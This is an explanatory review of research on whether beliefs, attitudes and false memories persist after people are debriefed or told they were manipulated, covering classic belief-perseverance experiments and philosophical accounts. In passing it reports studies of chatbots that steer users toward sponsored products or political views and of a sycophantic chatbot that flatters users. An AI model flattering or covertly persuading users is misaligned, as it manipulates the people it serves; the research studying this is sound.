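# Do induced beliefs and attitudes persist after people learn they were manipulated?

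## What would show that disclosure undoes an influence?

People sometimes believe or like something because somebody else arranged it, for example by giving them an invented test score or repeatedly showing them a brand name. *Disclosure* means telling people that they were, are or will be subject to such an influence. Disclosures vary in how much they reveal about the influence's source, method or purpose, or about whether what it conveyed was false. Psychologists have studied the effects of disclosure since at least the 1960s, at first mostly because they deceived participants in their own experiments and had to correct the deception afterwards. Later studies examined corrected news reports and, most recently, conversations with AI systems.

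*What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) reports an experiment in which students watched a short video of a woman in a gray jacket screaming at a man while a thief stole from his bag. A memory test then asked what color hair "the woman in the red jacket" had. When a later question asked about the jacket's color, some students answered red. The experimenters then gave some students an ordinary *debriefing* (disclosure by an experimenter after a manipulation), telling them that the test had contained misinformation and why the study needed it. About eight days later, the students retook the test without the leading question. Among misled students who had answered red the first time, 78% of those who received the ordinary debriefing answered red again, compared with 77% of those who received none.

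The two percentages alone don't show that the debriefing was useless, because they have other possible explanations. The experimenters did not mention the jacket in the debriefing, so a student could believe everything they said and still trust the memory of red. A student might also have remembered the earlier answer and repeated it. And because the question offered only three options, some students would have picked red without any prompting.

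Several institutions require disclosure, so it matters whether disclosure undoes an influence. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, as reproduced in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, requires psychologists to explain a deception as early as is feasible, at the latest when data collection ends, and to take reasonable steps to correct misconceptions they know about. Researchers usually debrief on the assumption that this eliminates the effects of what participants saw, according to *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024). Advertising regulators in many countries require sellers to mark paid promotion, and the European Union's AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Such labels might be worth having even if they did not undo the influence,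 because people have an interest in knowing who is addressing them.

### Beliefs, attitudes and choices

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the jacket was red or that a vaccine is dangerous. An *attitude* is a liking or disliking. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define it as a person's general evaluation of something, and they count beliefs among the things that can support one, along with feelings, memories and people's perceptions of their own behavior. News that a report was false directly contradicts a belief based on it, but affects an attitude only to the extent that the attitude still depends on that belief. Tormala and Rucker note that people often forget much of the information behind an attitude once they have formed it. Someone who came to dislike a politician over an invented scandal could stop believing in the scandal but still dislike the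 politician.

Choices need to be measured separately because people do not always act on their attitudes. Tormala and Rucker describe a 1934 study in which American hotel and restaurant proprietors expressed much more negative attitudes toward serving a young Chinese couple than they showed when such a couple arrived. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured a choice. Participants picked an e-book through a search engine or a chatbot, either of which might promote certain titles, and then decided whether to keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the group. They decided again after learning which titles were sponsored, and the proportion keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that a chatbot had actively persuaded.

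The answer can also depend on whether people are asked what they believe or what they remember, because a person can still have an image of an event they know never happened. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* reports an experiment in which 20 people saw doctored videos of actions they had not performed. After debriefing, their belief in the fake actions was no higher than their belief in actions new to them, but their ratings of what they remembered followed a partly different pattern.

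Researchers can measure attitudes directly or indirectly. A *direct measure* asks people for their attitude, usually on a rating scale. An *indirect measure* infers it from their speed or errors in another task. In one task described by Tormala and Rucker, a word like "strawberries" or "bombs" flashes on a screen for a few milliseconds, and the participant then classifies an adjective as good or bad. People respond faster when they evaluate the word and the adjective the same way, so their speed indicates how they feel about strawberries. Many researchers call the result an "implicit" attitude, but *Implicit?*, a review of that term in attitude research, recommends dropping it because different authors mean different things by it. "Direct" and "indirect" describe only the procedure. The distinction matters here because people who have just heard a disclosure can adjust their ratings more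 easily than their reaction times.

A test of whether disclosure undoes an influence has to measure what the influence changed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a banner warned participants that a chatbot tended to flatter its users. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. Measuring only trust would have made the warning look modestly successful.

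### What people learn, and when

Telling people they were misled can mean different things. An experimenter may tell them that the information they received was false, which removes whatever support it gave their belief. Sometimes, however, there is no false information to retract. If a man likes a brand name because he has seen it twenty times, the experimenter can tell him only that something other than evidence caused his liking. Seeing the name repeatedly gave him no claim that could turn out to be false, and he can reasonably reply that he does like it.

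Disclosure may also reveal that someone intended the effect. That is a reason to trust the speaker less, although a paid advocate can still offer a sound argument. Experiments so far have produced different results on how much this knowledge adds. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* compared a bare correction of a false report with corrections that attributed the report to an honest error or to a lie. Similar proportions of the three groups (27%, 23% and 28%) recalled the correction but still relied on the false report. Intent mattered more in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which studied political persuasion. *Identity disclosure* tells people that the speaker is an AI system, and *intent disclosure* tells them what the system is trying to make them think or do. Adding the intent to an otherwise identical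 notice reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect. Unlike those in the first experiment, these participants read the notice before they had formed any opinion of the arguments it concerned.

What disclosure can achieve depends on its timing. A *forewarning* comes before the influence, a label can accompany it, and a debriefing or a *retraction* (a later statement that an earlier report was false) comes afterwards. A forewarned listener can argue back or stop listening, so the belief may never form. Someone who learns of the influence afterwards already holds the belief and may already have used it to explain other things. Greenspan and Loftus, reviewing earlier memory research, report that warnings before misinformation generally work better than warnings after it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that its warnings reduced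 persuasion by 48.1%. That figure measures how much persuasion the warnings prevented, so it doesn't estimate how much people would give up if they heard the same warning the next day.

### Three groups and the share retained

To learn what a disclosure undoes, an experimenter needs to assign people at random to three groups. The control group never meets the influence. The undisclosed group meets it and hears nothing more. The disclosed group meets it and then receives the disclosure. If $C$, $U$ and $D$ stand for the average scores of the control, undisclosed and disclosed groups, the *share retained* is

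$$\text{share retained} = \frac{D - C}{U - C}$$

Suppose people rate a company from 0 to 100. The control group gives it 50 on average, people who read an invented favorable report give it 70, and people who read the report and then learn that it was invented give it 60. The report raised the rating by 20 points, and 10 of those points remain after disclosure, so the share retained is one half.

An experiment needs both comparison groups to measure how much of an effect disclosure removes. Without the control group, an experimenter sees a fall from 70 to 60 but cannot tell whether disclosure removed half of the effect or all of it. Without the undisclosed group, the experimenter sees that 60 exceeds 50, so some of the effect remains, but cannot tell what fraction. Greenspan and Loftus's first study had this second problem because it lacked a group of misled students who received no debriefing.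 Debriefed students still chose red more often than the controls did, but the study could not show how much of the effect the debriefing had removed. Their second study added the missing group.

Comparing the same people before and after disclosure is a weaker substitute. In *Debriefing works*, a follow-up of people who had read fake news stories in an experiment, false memories and false beliefs both declined in the week after a detailed debriefing, but some of that decline might have come from the passage of time. Participants also found the debunked stories less believable than new fake ones, which is better evidence that the debriefing itself reduced belief.

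Clayton and colleagues used all three groups. Misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points over a control group that read placebo content. Among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points above the control group. The share retained is 8.4/14.3, or about 59%. The standard error of the remaining 8.4 points is 2.9, so it is fairly safe to say that some of the effect survived the debriefing. The debriefing seems to have removed 5.9 points, but with a standard error of 3.6, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 13 points. The true share retained might therefore be close to zero or close to 100%. A ratio of two noisy differences is noisier than either, and many experiments large enough to detect an influence are too small to estimate what fraction of it disclosure removes.

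The share can also fall below zero. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* measured belief in false claims after a delay and found averages of 4.29 among people who had never seen the claims, 5.06 among people who had seen them, and 3.82 among people who had seen them together with a fact-check. The formula gives −0.47/0.77, or about −0.6, because people who saw the fact-check with the claims believed them less than people who had never seen them. The fact-check canceled the earlier exposure and also supplied knowledge that the control group lacked. A fourth group, who saw only the fact-check and were tested immediately, averaged 2.37, well below the control group's 4.29. To separate these two effects, an experimenter has to give the disclosure to some people who were never exposed to the influence.

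The share retained is an average, so it also doesn't show how the change is distributed. A share of one half could mean that everyone moved halfway back, or that half the people returned completely and the rest did not move. The second pattern would suggest that some people rejected or forgot the disclosure, and it calls for a different remedy from the first.

### What can mislead

People do not always believe a disclosure. An experimenter who debriefs participants has just admitted to deceiving them, and as Greenspan and Loftus point out, they may suspect that the debriefing is setting them up for another deception. Participants who think the debriefing is false have no reason to revise their beliefs. The share retained will then be high, but researchers can learn little from it about whether beliefs persist after people accept that the evidence for them has been discredited. Asking participants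 whether they remember and believe the disclosure helps to separate these cases.

The reverse problem is that people in the undisclosed group may have worked out for themselves what was going on. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.3% of the people whom a chatbot actively steered said they had noticed some bias, so disclosure is only partly new to them. Gawronski and Corneille (2024), in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, found surprisingly little strong evidence for the common claim that people do not know what caused their attitudes. If they are right, some disclosures fail because people already know the information.

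Participants may also give the answer they think the experimenter wants. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,252 people by telling some of them what the researchers expected. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar with a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected larger gifts, 57% identified this as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those who weren't told. The group that was told gave 35 cents on average and the other group gave 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the three experiments, any effect of telling participants what was expected was probably smaller than 0.20 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, mostly of students tested in person, had estimated the effect at 0.21.

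These results are reassuring for online experiments, but a debriefing puts more pressure on participants than a stated hypothesis does, because it tells them which answer is correct and few want to look as though they missed the point. The pressure is stronger still in the improved debriefing that Clayton and colleagues designed, which required participants to read a fact-check and then click a button affirming that they knew the information was false. Their beliefs became more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale. Part of that gain may have come from participants trying to be consistent with what they had just affirmed, and Clayton and colleagues call for research on whether the change is sincere and lasting.

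Lasting change is the hardest part to establish because many experimenters measure beliefs within minutes of the disclosure, while people still remember its wording. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people who saw a false claim with a fact-check gave it an average belief rating of 1.92 when tested immediately, while a separate group tested after a delay gave it 3.82. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, describe an earlier experiment in which corrected beliefs drifted back toward their starting level over a month to the extent that people forgot the correction. They therefore retested their own participants after a week or a month. However, some participants drop out before delayed tests. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers implanted detailed false memories and then debriefed everyone. Three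 days later, 101 of 123 participants answered a follow-up survey, and those who most resented the deception may have been the least likely to reply.

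## Do people give up a belief when told that its evidence was invented?

*Belief perseverance* means continuing to hold a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. In the 1970s, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and their colleagues at Stanford University studied it by giving people invented evidence and letting them form a belief. The researchers then admitted in a debriefing that they had invented the evidence, and asked people what they now believed.

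### The suicide-note experiments

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked participants to distinguish authentic suicide notes from fake ones, describing the task as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. The task was new to the participants, so they probably had little idea of how well they were doing. The experimenters then told each participant that she had succeeded or failed, though they had assigned these results at random in advance. The two experiments included 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates.

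Some participants then learned in a debriefing that their result was random. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that they understood and accepted the debriefing. The feedback still strongly influenced how well they expected to do at the task in future and how they rated their ability.

A participant who still thought she was good at the task might have been right. But participants were told at random that they had succeeded or failed, so the two groups should have been about equally able. If everyone had disregarded the feedback, the groups' average ratings would have been about equal too.

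In the second experiment, observers watched each participant receive her feedback and overheard the debriefing. They also kept their first impressions of her ability. The observers were judging somebody else, so this result counts against the idea that people hold on to false feedback only to protect their self-image. It also makes the effect less likely to depend on private memories of doing the task, such as feeling confident about particular notes.

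The experimenters compared an *outcome debriefing*, in which they told participants only that the feedback was false, with a *process debriefing*, in which they also explained how false impressions can survive such news. Participants' mistaken views of themselves persisted substantially after the outcome debriefing, whereas the process debriefing generally eliminated those views. However, participants given the process debriefing also learned exactly which answers would count as a mistake, so some may have corrected their ratings more than their beliefs. Later researchers have tested fuller debriefings under better controls.

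### Two firefighters and an invented rule

People care about their own abilities and have a lifetime of other evidence about them. Anderson and colleagues tested whether people also persevere in beliefs they have no stake in. They chose the question of whether people who like taking risks make good firefighters. Their first experiment involved 70 Stanford undergraduates.

Each participant outside the control group read a booklet about two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful. It gave background details such as age and hobbies, along with each man's answers to five problems from a "Risky-Conservative Choice Test", each offering a risky option and a cautious one. In half of the booklets the successful firefighter preferred the risky options, suggesting a positive relationship between risk-taking and success. In the other half he preferred the cautious ones, suggesting a negative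 relationship. Participants had to work out the relationship and write a one-page explanation of it.

Two-thirds of these participants then read a debriefing. They learned that the experimenters had assigned them at random to one version of the booklet, had given other participants the opposite version, had made up the information in it, and did not know the true relationship. The experimenters asked them to disregard the fictitious cases and answer the remaining questions from their personal beliefs. The other third received no debriefing. A control group of ten people answered the same questions without learning which firefighter had succeeded.

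One question asked what percentage of risky choices highly successful firefighters would make on the test, and what percentage failed firefighters would make. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a score between 100 and −100, which Anderson and colleagues called the test's perceived validity. The control group averaged 25.5, so people tended to associate risk-taking with success before seeing any cases. Those who read the positive cases averaged 51.8 without a debriefing and 36.0 with one. The share retained is

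$$\frac{36.0-25.5}{51.8-25.5}=\frac{10.5}{26.3}\approx 40\%$$

Those who read the negative cases averaged −14.2 without a debriefing and −1.3 with one, which gives

$$\frac{-1.3-25.5}{-14.2-25.5}=\frac{-26.8}{-39.7}\approx 68\%$$

The debriefing did not fully undo the effect of the cases. The debriefed group's score of −1.3 is almost exactly that of someone who sees no relationship, but people who had never seen the cases did see one, and they scored nearly 27 points higher.

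These percentages depend heavily on a control group of ten, and the experimenters ran that group in separate sessions, so random assignment did not protect the comparison. The design allows another calculation that leaves the control group out. Because the booklets pushed people in opposite directions, the gap between the positive and negative groups measures the influence of both together:

$$\text{share retained}=\frac{D_{+}-D_{-}}{U_{+}-U_{-}}$$

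Here $D_{+}$ and $D_{-}$ are the average scores of debriefed people who read positive and negative cases, and $U_{+}$ and $U_{-}$ are the averages for those who were not debriefed. For perceived validity, the gap was 66.0 points without debriefing and 37.3 points with it, so about 57% of it remained. The other two measures asked participants to predict how four new trainees would turn out and how firefighters would answer five new test problems, and about 71% of the gap remained on each.

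Anderson and colleagues also combined the three measures into one score. Their test statistics for that score imply that 66% of the gap survived, with a 95% interval from roughly 31% to 132%. (A share above 100% would mean that the debriefing had strengthened the belief.) The experiment establishes that a good part of the effect survived, but it was too small to support their conclusion that participants' theories had survived "virtually intact". They drew that conclusion because the drop after debriefing was not statistically significant. With 10 people in each group without a debriefing and 20 in each debriefed group, the experiment would miss a true halving of the effect about half of the time.

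### What writing an explanation added

In the first experiment, every participant outside the control group had explained the relationship before learning that it was fictitious. Anderson and colleagues suspected that explaining it made the belief harder to give up, so they varied this in a second experiment. Sixty students in six groups of ten read the same cases. Some wrote an explanation and then received a debriefing, some received only the debriefing, and some did neither. The debriefing was also more complete, because the experimenters now said that they had invented both the firefighters' success and their test answers, whereas in the first experiment they had disowned only one of the two.

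The second experiment had no control group, so the percentages below are based on the gap between the positive and negative groups. Each is the gap that remained after debriefing, as a percentage of the gap among participants who were not debriefed.

| Measure | No debriefing, no explanation | Debriefing after writing an explanation | Debriefing without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived validity | 111.4 | 74.3 (67%) | 53.5 (48%) |
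| Predictions for new trainees | 5.2 | 3.8 (73%) | 0.8 (15%) |
| Predictions for new test problems | 80.6 | 67.6 (84%) | 36.0 (45%) |

On the combined score, the test statistics imply that 74% of the gap remained among people who had written an explanation (95% interval 54% to 100%) and 39% among those who had not (21% to 60%). So some of the belief survived even in people who had not written an explanation, though less than in those who had. This time the debriefing also had a clear effect of its own, reducing the gap by more than half among people who wrote nothing.

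The individual measures are less consistent than the combined one. The effect of explaining on perceived validity was not significant, and all of it came from the negative groups. In the positive groups, people who had written an explanation averaged 39.0 and those who had not averaged 39.5. For predictions about new trainees, the 15% that remained among people who had not written an explanation could easily be due to chance.

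The experiment also lacked a group that wrote an explanation and received no debriefing, so it can't show whether writing an explanation made the debriefing less effective. Writing one may instead have strengthened the belief beforehand, so that it started out stronger and then weakened as much as everyone else's. Anderson and colleagues cite some support for this second possibility, a 1977 experiment in which explaining a merely possible event in someone's life made people think it more likely. In either case, people who wrote an explanation would hold the belief more strongly after the debriefing than people who didn't.

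Participants do not seem to have disbelieved the debriefing. When Anderson and colleagues interviewed them afterwards, all of them could describe it accurately and none suspected that it was untrue. They said that the relationship they had examined seemed to be the right one, and that the two invented cases had little to do with it. Several worried on the experimenters' behalf about the people who had received the opposite booklet. One student who had read the positive cases predicted that the study would fail because it would be impossible to convince anybody that the relationship was negative.

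Participants might also have kept their beliefs to stay consistent with what they had said before the debriefing, when they stated the relationship they found in the cases. However, Anderson and colleagues had asked them only what the two cases showed, not what they themselves believed. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment that used the same materials without this question and still found that beliefs persisted.

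### Explanations and transparent denials

Anderson and colleagues proposed that beliefs persevere partly because people look for a causal explanation when they notice a striking fact. A student who reads that the bold firefighter succeeded may picture him entering a burning building while his timid colleague stands outside. A student who reads the opposite may picture a careful man weighing the dangers while a reckless one endangers everybody. When the student learns that the cases were fictitious, the explanation is as plausible as before and continues to support the belief. They compare this to a scientist who has explained why early humans settled in some region and still finds the settlement likely after the fossils turn out to be worthless.

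The content of the written explanations gave this account some further support. In the first experiment, some participants gave a general reason why risk-taking should help or hurt a firefighter, while others only restated the two men's answers. Beliefs survived the debriefing better among those who gave a general reason. The account predicts this, because a restatement of the two cases gives people no reason to keep the belief once they learn that the cases were invented. But this correlation could also arise if people who already found the relationship believable could more easily think of reasons for it. In the second experiment, the correlation was smaller and not significant. Later work has mostly supported the account. According to a summary in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, people who write causal explanations for a claim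 show more perseverance, and people who write explanations for an alternative claim show less.

Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985), in *The Transparency of Denial*, told participants beforehand that the feedback they received would be false. The feedback still affected participants' estimates of how well they had performed, although it did not affect ratings of their ability in the same way. The causal-explanation account does not readily predict this result.

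This is awkward for the causal-explanation account, in which people accept evidence, explain it, and keep the explanation after they learn that the evidence was false. Someone who knows from the outset that her score is fictitious has no success or failure to explain. If the score still affects her judgment, false information can influence people who never believed it, and a debriefing can fail for reasons unrelated to what people did with the information while they believed it.

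The alternative is that denials are "transparent". To understand the statement that a high score is false, a person has to think of the high score. If that thought affects her later judgment and the word "false" does not, her judgment will be roughly what it would have been without the denial. On this account, it should matter little whether the denial comes before or after the feedback, because she has to think of the high score either way. That would also limit what a forewarning can achieve, although it could still prevent much of the influence.

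A defender of the causal-explanation account could reply that a forewarned participant might still idly consider why she would be good at judging suicide notes and be influenced by her own answer. The 1977 experiment suggests that people can be swayed by explaining something they know is hypothetical. But this reply changes the account, because explaining an outcome would then be enough to produce the effect, whether or not the person had ever accepted that the outcome was real.

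The denial-transparency account also does not fully explain the second firefighter experiment, because all of the debriefed participants read the same denial, yet those who had written explanations kept more of the belief. Both processes may occur and affect different judgments. An estimate of performance is close to what the feedback stated, so merely having a high or low score in mind could shift it. A rating of ability requires a further step from the score to a lasting trait, which an explanation would supply. This would fit Wegner and colleagues' finding that the two measures showed different patterns, but it is an interpretation made after the fact.

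### How well the findings have held up

Large modern replications of the suicide-note and firefighter experiments are scarce. The percentages calculated above come from 130 students at one university, who all answered in the same session as the debriefing. They are good evidence that perseverance occurs, but we can't infer much from them about how large it usually is or how long it lasts.

Results vary widely across modern experiments with other materials. The 59% that Clayton and colleagues found for vaccine misinformation is close to the firefighter figures, though also very uncertain. By contrast, in *Unringing the bell*, 52% of participants believed before the debriefing in an event that had never happened to them, compared with 6.8% immediately afterwards and 8% three days later. The study had no undebriefed group, but a fall of that size within one session is unlikely to have another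 cause. Participants who had held a false belief were about as likely as the others to answer the later survey, so dropouts are less likely to explain the 8%.

The memories faded more slowly than the beliefs. The proportion of participants reporting a false memory fell from 13.8% before the debriefing to 11% just after it and 6% three days later. Likewise, in *Debriefing works*, most of the false memories of news stories that remained after a week were of stories people no longer believed.

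Differences in what participants were told afterwards may explain much of the contrast between these studies. Researchers who implant a memory of a childhood event can later say that the event did not happen, which directly contradicts the belief. The firefighter debriefing discredited two cases but didn't contradict what participants believed about firefighters in general, and the experimenters said they didn't know whether that belief was true. Similarly, participants in the suicide-note study learned that their scores were meaningless, but not whether they were good or bad at the task. If this explanation is right, belief perseverance should be strongest when a disclosure removes the evidence but leaves the question open. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of disclosure using the same belief.

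### Is perseverance a mistake?

In everyday life, it is usually hard to say how far a belief should change when someone challenges it. Anderson and colleagues studied invented evidence because they thought the answer was clear in that case. If all the evidence behind a belief turns out to be worthless, and the believer accepts this, the belief "ought to revert to its original state". Debriefed participants in the firefighter experiment should therefore have given the same answers, on average, as the control group.

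They allowed for exceptions, since reading a fictitious case might draw someone's attention to a real mechanism or remind her of genuine evidence that she had given too little weight. A student who had never thought about firefighting might realize that the job requires physical courage. It would be reasonable for her belief to stay changed after she learned that the case was invented, because the job does require courage.

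But this defense can't apply to both groups. Compared with the control group, people who read the positive cases ended up thinking the relationship was more positive, and people who read the negative cases ended up thinking it was more negative. The real relationship can't differ from the control group's estimate in both directions, so at least one group moved away from the truth. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the processes behind perseverance are often useful but can produce unwarranted beliefs. Their argument shows that at least one group went wrong, but it doesn't identify a step at which any particular student reasoned badly.

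The philosopher Gilbert Harman used experiments of this kind to argue for a more forgiving standard in *Change in View* (1986), a book about how people should revise their beliefs. He contrasted two theories, the *foundations theory* and the *coherence theory*. As Feldman (1989) explains in a review of the book, the first requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to give up any belief they don't have an adequate justification for. The second lets people keep a belief unless they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good.

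Harman's main objection to the foundations theory is that people would have few beliefs left if they had to abandon every belief whose justification they had forgotten. Most people cannot say where they learned that a given city is a capital or that a given food is poisonous, and trying to remember would fill their minds with information they will never need. According to *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992), Harman took the experiments on discredited evidence to show that people do not keep track of which beliefs support which, and so cannot tell when new information undermines the basis of something they believe. On the coherence theory, a person in that position can rationally keep the belief.

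Forgetting does not describe the firefighter experiments well, however. Participants had read the cases minutes earlier and could explain exactly what was wrong with them, but denied that this mattered to their opinion. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that perseverance in such cases is irrational even by Harman's standard. A debriefed person has learned that her reasons were bad, rather than merely losing track of them, so under the coherence theory she should give up the belief.

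Whether Godden is right depends on a participant's reasons when she answered. If she still believed in the relationship because of the two cases, she knew her reasons were bad and should have dropped the belief. If she now believed it because of her story about burning buildings, the debriefing did not undermine that reason. Feldman holds that people need a current justification for a belief, which can be a new one if they have forgotten the original. He therefore rejects the idea that a belief is acceptable until something undermines it. He no longer knows how he learned who the governor of New York is, but his belief is justified because he knows that he is generally right about prominent politicians and that nobody has corrected him lately. His belief that it will be sunny for next Sunday's picnic is unjustified if he has neither a forecast nor a similar general reason to trust it. By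 this standard, a participant who thought of a good general argument about firefighting can justifiably keep some of her belief, but one who merely restated the cases cannot.

Doyle, a computer scientist who had built programs that record the reasons for their conclusions, thought the two theories were closer than Harman supposed. His programs represented a reason as a rule with three parts: statements that must be believed, statements that must not be believed, and a conclusion. Harman's preference for keeping beliefs can be written as a rule of this sort:

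$$(\{\},\ \{\text{“}\alpha\text{ has been directly challenged”}\},\ \alpha)$$

Under the rule, the program keeps believing $\alpha$, without needing supporting evidence, unless it believes that someone has directly challenged $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is the belief that bold people make better firefighters. The experimenters challenged the two cases but not $\alpha$ itself, so a program following this rule would keep the belief, much as the students did. To make the program return to its starting point, a programmer would have to add a second exception for when $\alpha$'s source proves worthless. The program would then need a record of where $\alpha$ came from, the kind of record Harman thought people do not keep.

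Peter Gärdenfors, another philosopher who favored the coherence theory, argued that keeping such records is rarely worth the effort, since people seldom have a justification withdrawn. This argument is reasonable for beliefs in general, but it is weaker when somebody explicitly withdraws a justification minutes after supplying it, because the believer then needs no long-term record. Coherence theories can also accommodate such cases. In an example of Gärdenfors's that Doyle discusses, someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is therefore wearing his hat. If rain is Oscar's only reason to wear the hat, a person who stops believing that it is raining should also stop believing that Oscar is wearing it.

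It also matters whether the evidence was ever any good. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should sometimes keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported but their present evidence does not, and that dropping them would predictably make their beliefs less accurate. This applies to people whose evidence has deteriorated. For example, a traveler who read a reliable map yesterday and has lost it today should still trust what she learned from it. The firefighter participants were more like a traveler who learns that the map was invented.

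The debriefing also gave participants a reason to doubt their own explanations, because they learned that other students had received the opposite cases and had been able to explain those too. They could infer that they would probably have explained the opposite conclusion just as convincingly, so the ease with which they had explained their own cases was poor evidence that the relationship was real. They could then have tried to write the opposite explanation, compared the two, and kept whatever preference was left. Anderson and colleagues suspected that participants did not do this unprompted, because people tend to look for explanations only when something surprises them, and the debriefing gave them no new result to explain.

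## Can a fuller debriefing remove what remains?

Ross and colleagues' process debriefing worked better than simply telling participants that the feedback was false, which suggested that experimenters could undo more of an effect by explaining more. Later researchers tried other additions, such as discrediting the test behind a false score or naming the exact detail that participants had wrong. The results have been good for false memories but mostly poor for hurt feelings.

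### Discrediting the test as well as the score

A participant who learns that her suicide-note score was random can still wonder how well she really did. She did sort the notes, so she presumably has a true score, and the invented one is her only starting point for guessing it. McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) suspected that this was why the outcome debriefing failed. Miketta's *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (2018) describes how they repeated the experiment with the two debriefings from 1975 and added a third, the *revised outcome debriefing*, in which the experimenters said that the score was false and that the test was bogus and measured no ability.

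After the standard outcome debriefing, the false feedback again affected how participants rated themselves. The process debriefing worked better, and the revised outcome debriefing worked best. The revised version was also the only one that stopped participants from brooding about the test.

A participant who learns only that her score was false can still wonder how well she really did. If she learns that the test measures nothing, she has no true score to wonder about, and any evidence she gathered for herself, such as having felt sure about certain notes, becomes irrelevant. McFarland and colleagues also thought that the process debriefing demanded more effort, since participants had to correct for a bias in their own thinking.

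Their explanation is that the false score acts as an *anchor*, a starting number that people adjust too little when they estimate something. People rely on anchors more when they are distracted, so distraction should increase perseverance. Miketta cites a 1979 experiment by Fleming and Arrowood that found the opposite. Participants who counted backwards from 200 in threes between hearing a false result and its retraction kept less of the belief. This is weak evidence against anchoring because participants would have used the anchor later, when they estimated their ability. Counting may instead have kept them from thinking of explanations for the result.

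### Failure, rejection and exclusion

Few people care much whether they can spot a fake suicide note, but Miketta and Malte Friese, at Saarland University in Germany, tested the revised outcome debriefing on false information meant to hurt. In 2019 they published five experiments on threats to self-esteem, and Miketta's dissertation adds two on social exclusion.

In the first experiment, some students had four minutes to solve 12 word puzzles that supposedly predicted academic success. The puzzles were so hard that they solved 1.25 on average. The experimenter marked the answers in red pen, expressed surprise at how few were right, and left behind a fake journal article with an average score of 7.2. Other students tried easy puzzles in what they took to be a pilot study. Half of each group then read a debriefing before rating their mood and self-esteem, and the other half gave their ratings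 first. In the debriefing, the students who had failed read that the puzzles were not an intelligence test, that the published average was invented, and that they had received the hard puzzles by chance. Everyone who read the debriefing ticked a box to confirm that they understood it.

In the second and third experiments, students recorded a video of themselves for a supposed study of online dating. They received ratings of their intelligence, likeability and attractiveness from two people who did not exist. The ratings averaged either 1.9 or 6.3 out of 7. In the exclusion experiments, students played Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game, with two invented players. Each player threw the ball to excluded students once and never again.

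The table gives the gap between the students who had the bad experience and their comparison group. The figures in parentheses are effect sizes in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). The last column compares the two gaps, as it did for the firefighter experiments.

| Experiment | Measure | Gap without debriefing | Gap after debriefing | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test (89 students) | Mood | 0.57 (0.89) | 0.59 (0.93) | 104% |
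| | Self-esteem | 0.38 (0.61) | 0.41 (0.73) | 108% |
| | Self-perception | 0.56 (0.66) | 0.61 (0.83) | 109% |
| Bad ratings (81 students) | Mood | 1.03 (1.39) | 0.37 (0.60) | 36% |
| | Self-esteem | 0.41 (0.64) | 0.40 (0.60) | 98% |
| | Self-perception | 0.48 (0.55) | 0.32 (0.55) | 67% |
| Bad ratings (93 students) | Seeing hostility in others | 0.21 (0.60) | 0.25 (0.63) | 119% |
| Exclusion (85 students) | Positive mood | 0.46 (0.75) | 0.38 (0.70) | 83% |
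| | Negative mood | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.23 (0.65) | 70% |
| Exclusion (92 students) | Positive mood | 0.50 (0.55) | 0.43 (0.62) | 86% |
| | Negative mood | 0.43 (0.69) | 0.39 (0.68) | 91% |

The debriefing hardly changed most of the gaps. The clear exception is mood after the dating ratings, where it removed almost two-thirds of the gap. Half of that change came from students who had received flattering ratings, whose mood was lower if they had already learned that nobody had rated them. The other half came from students who had received unflattering ratings, who were less hurt if they had already learned this.

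Each of these groups had only about 20 people, so the individual percentages are imprecise. Miketta therefore pooled four of the self-esteem experiments. Without a debriefing, the threatened students were 0.65 standard deviations worse off than the comparison group (95% interval 0.45 to 0.86). With one, they were still 0.55 worse off (0.27 to 0.83), which suggests that about 85% of the harm remained. Comparing threatened students with and without a debriefing gives a benefit of 0.22 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.42), which would leave about two-thirds of the harm. The two estimates probably differ because each comparison weights the experiments differently, but by either estimate most of the harm remained.

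Two of the experiments, with 144 and 123 students, included stronger remedies. Some students heard the debriefing from a trained experimenter, who could answer questions. Others read it and then wrote for eight minutes about times they had helped somebody, which was meant to restore a positive view of themselves. Both remedies raised the mood of students given bad dating ratings about halfway to that of students given flattering ones, although neither improvement was quite statistically significant. Neither remedy made a detectable difference after the failed test.

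In their survey of earlier work, Greenspan and Loftus cite Miketta and Friese's more personal debriefing among the revisions that tend to work better. Later in the article, they cite the same research as a case in which debriefing failed. The dissertation's figures fit the second description better.

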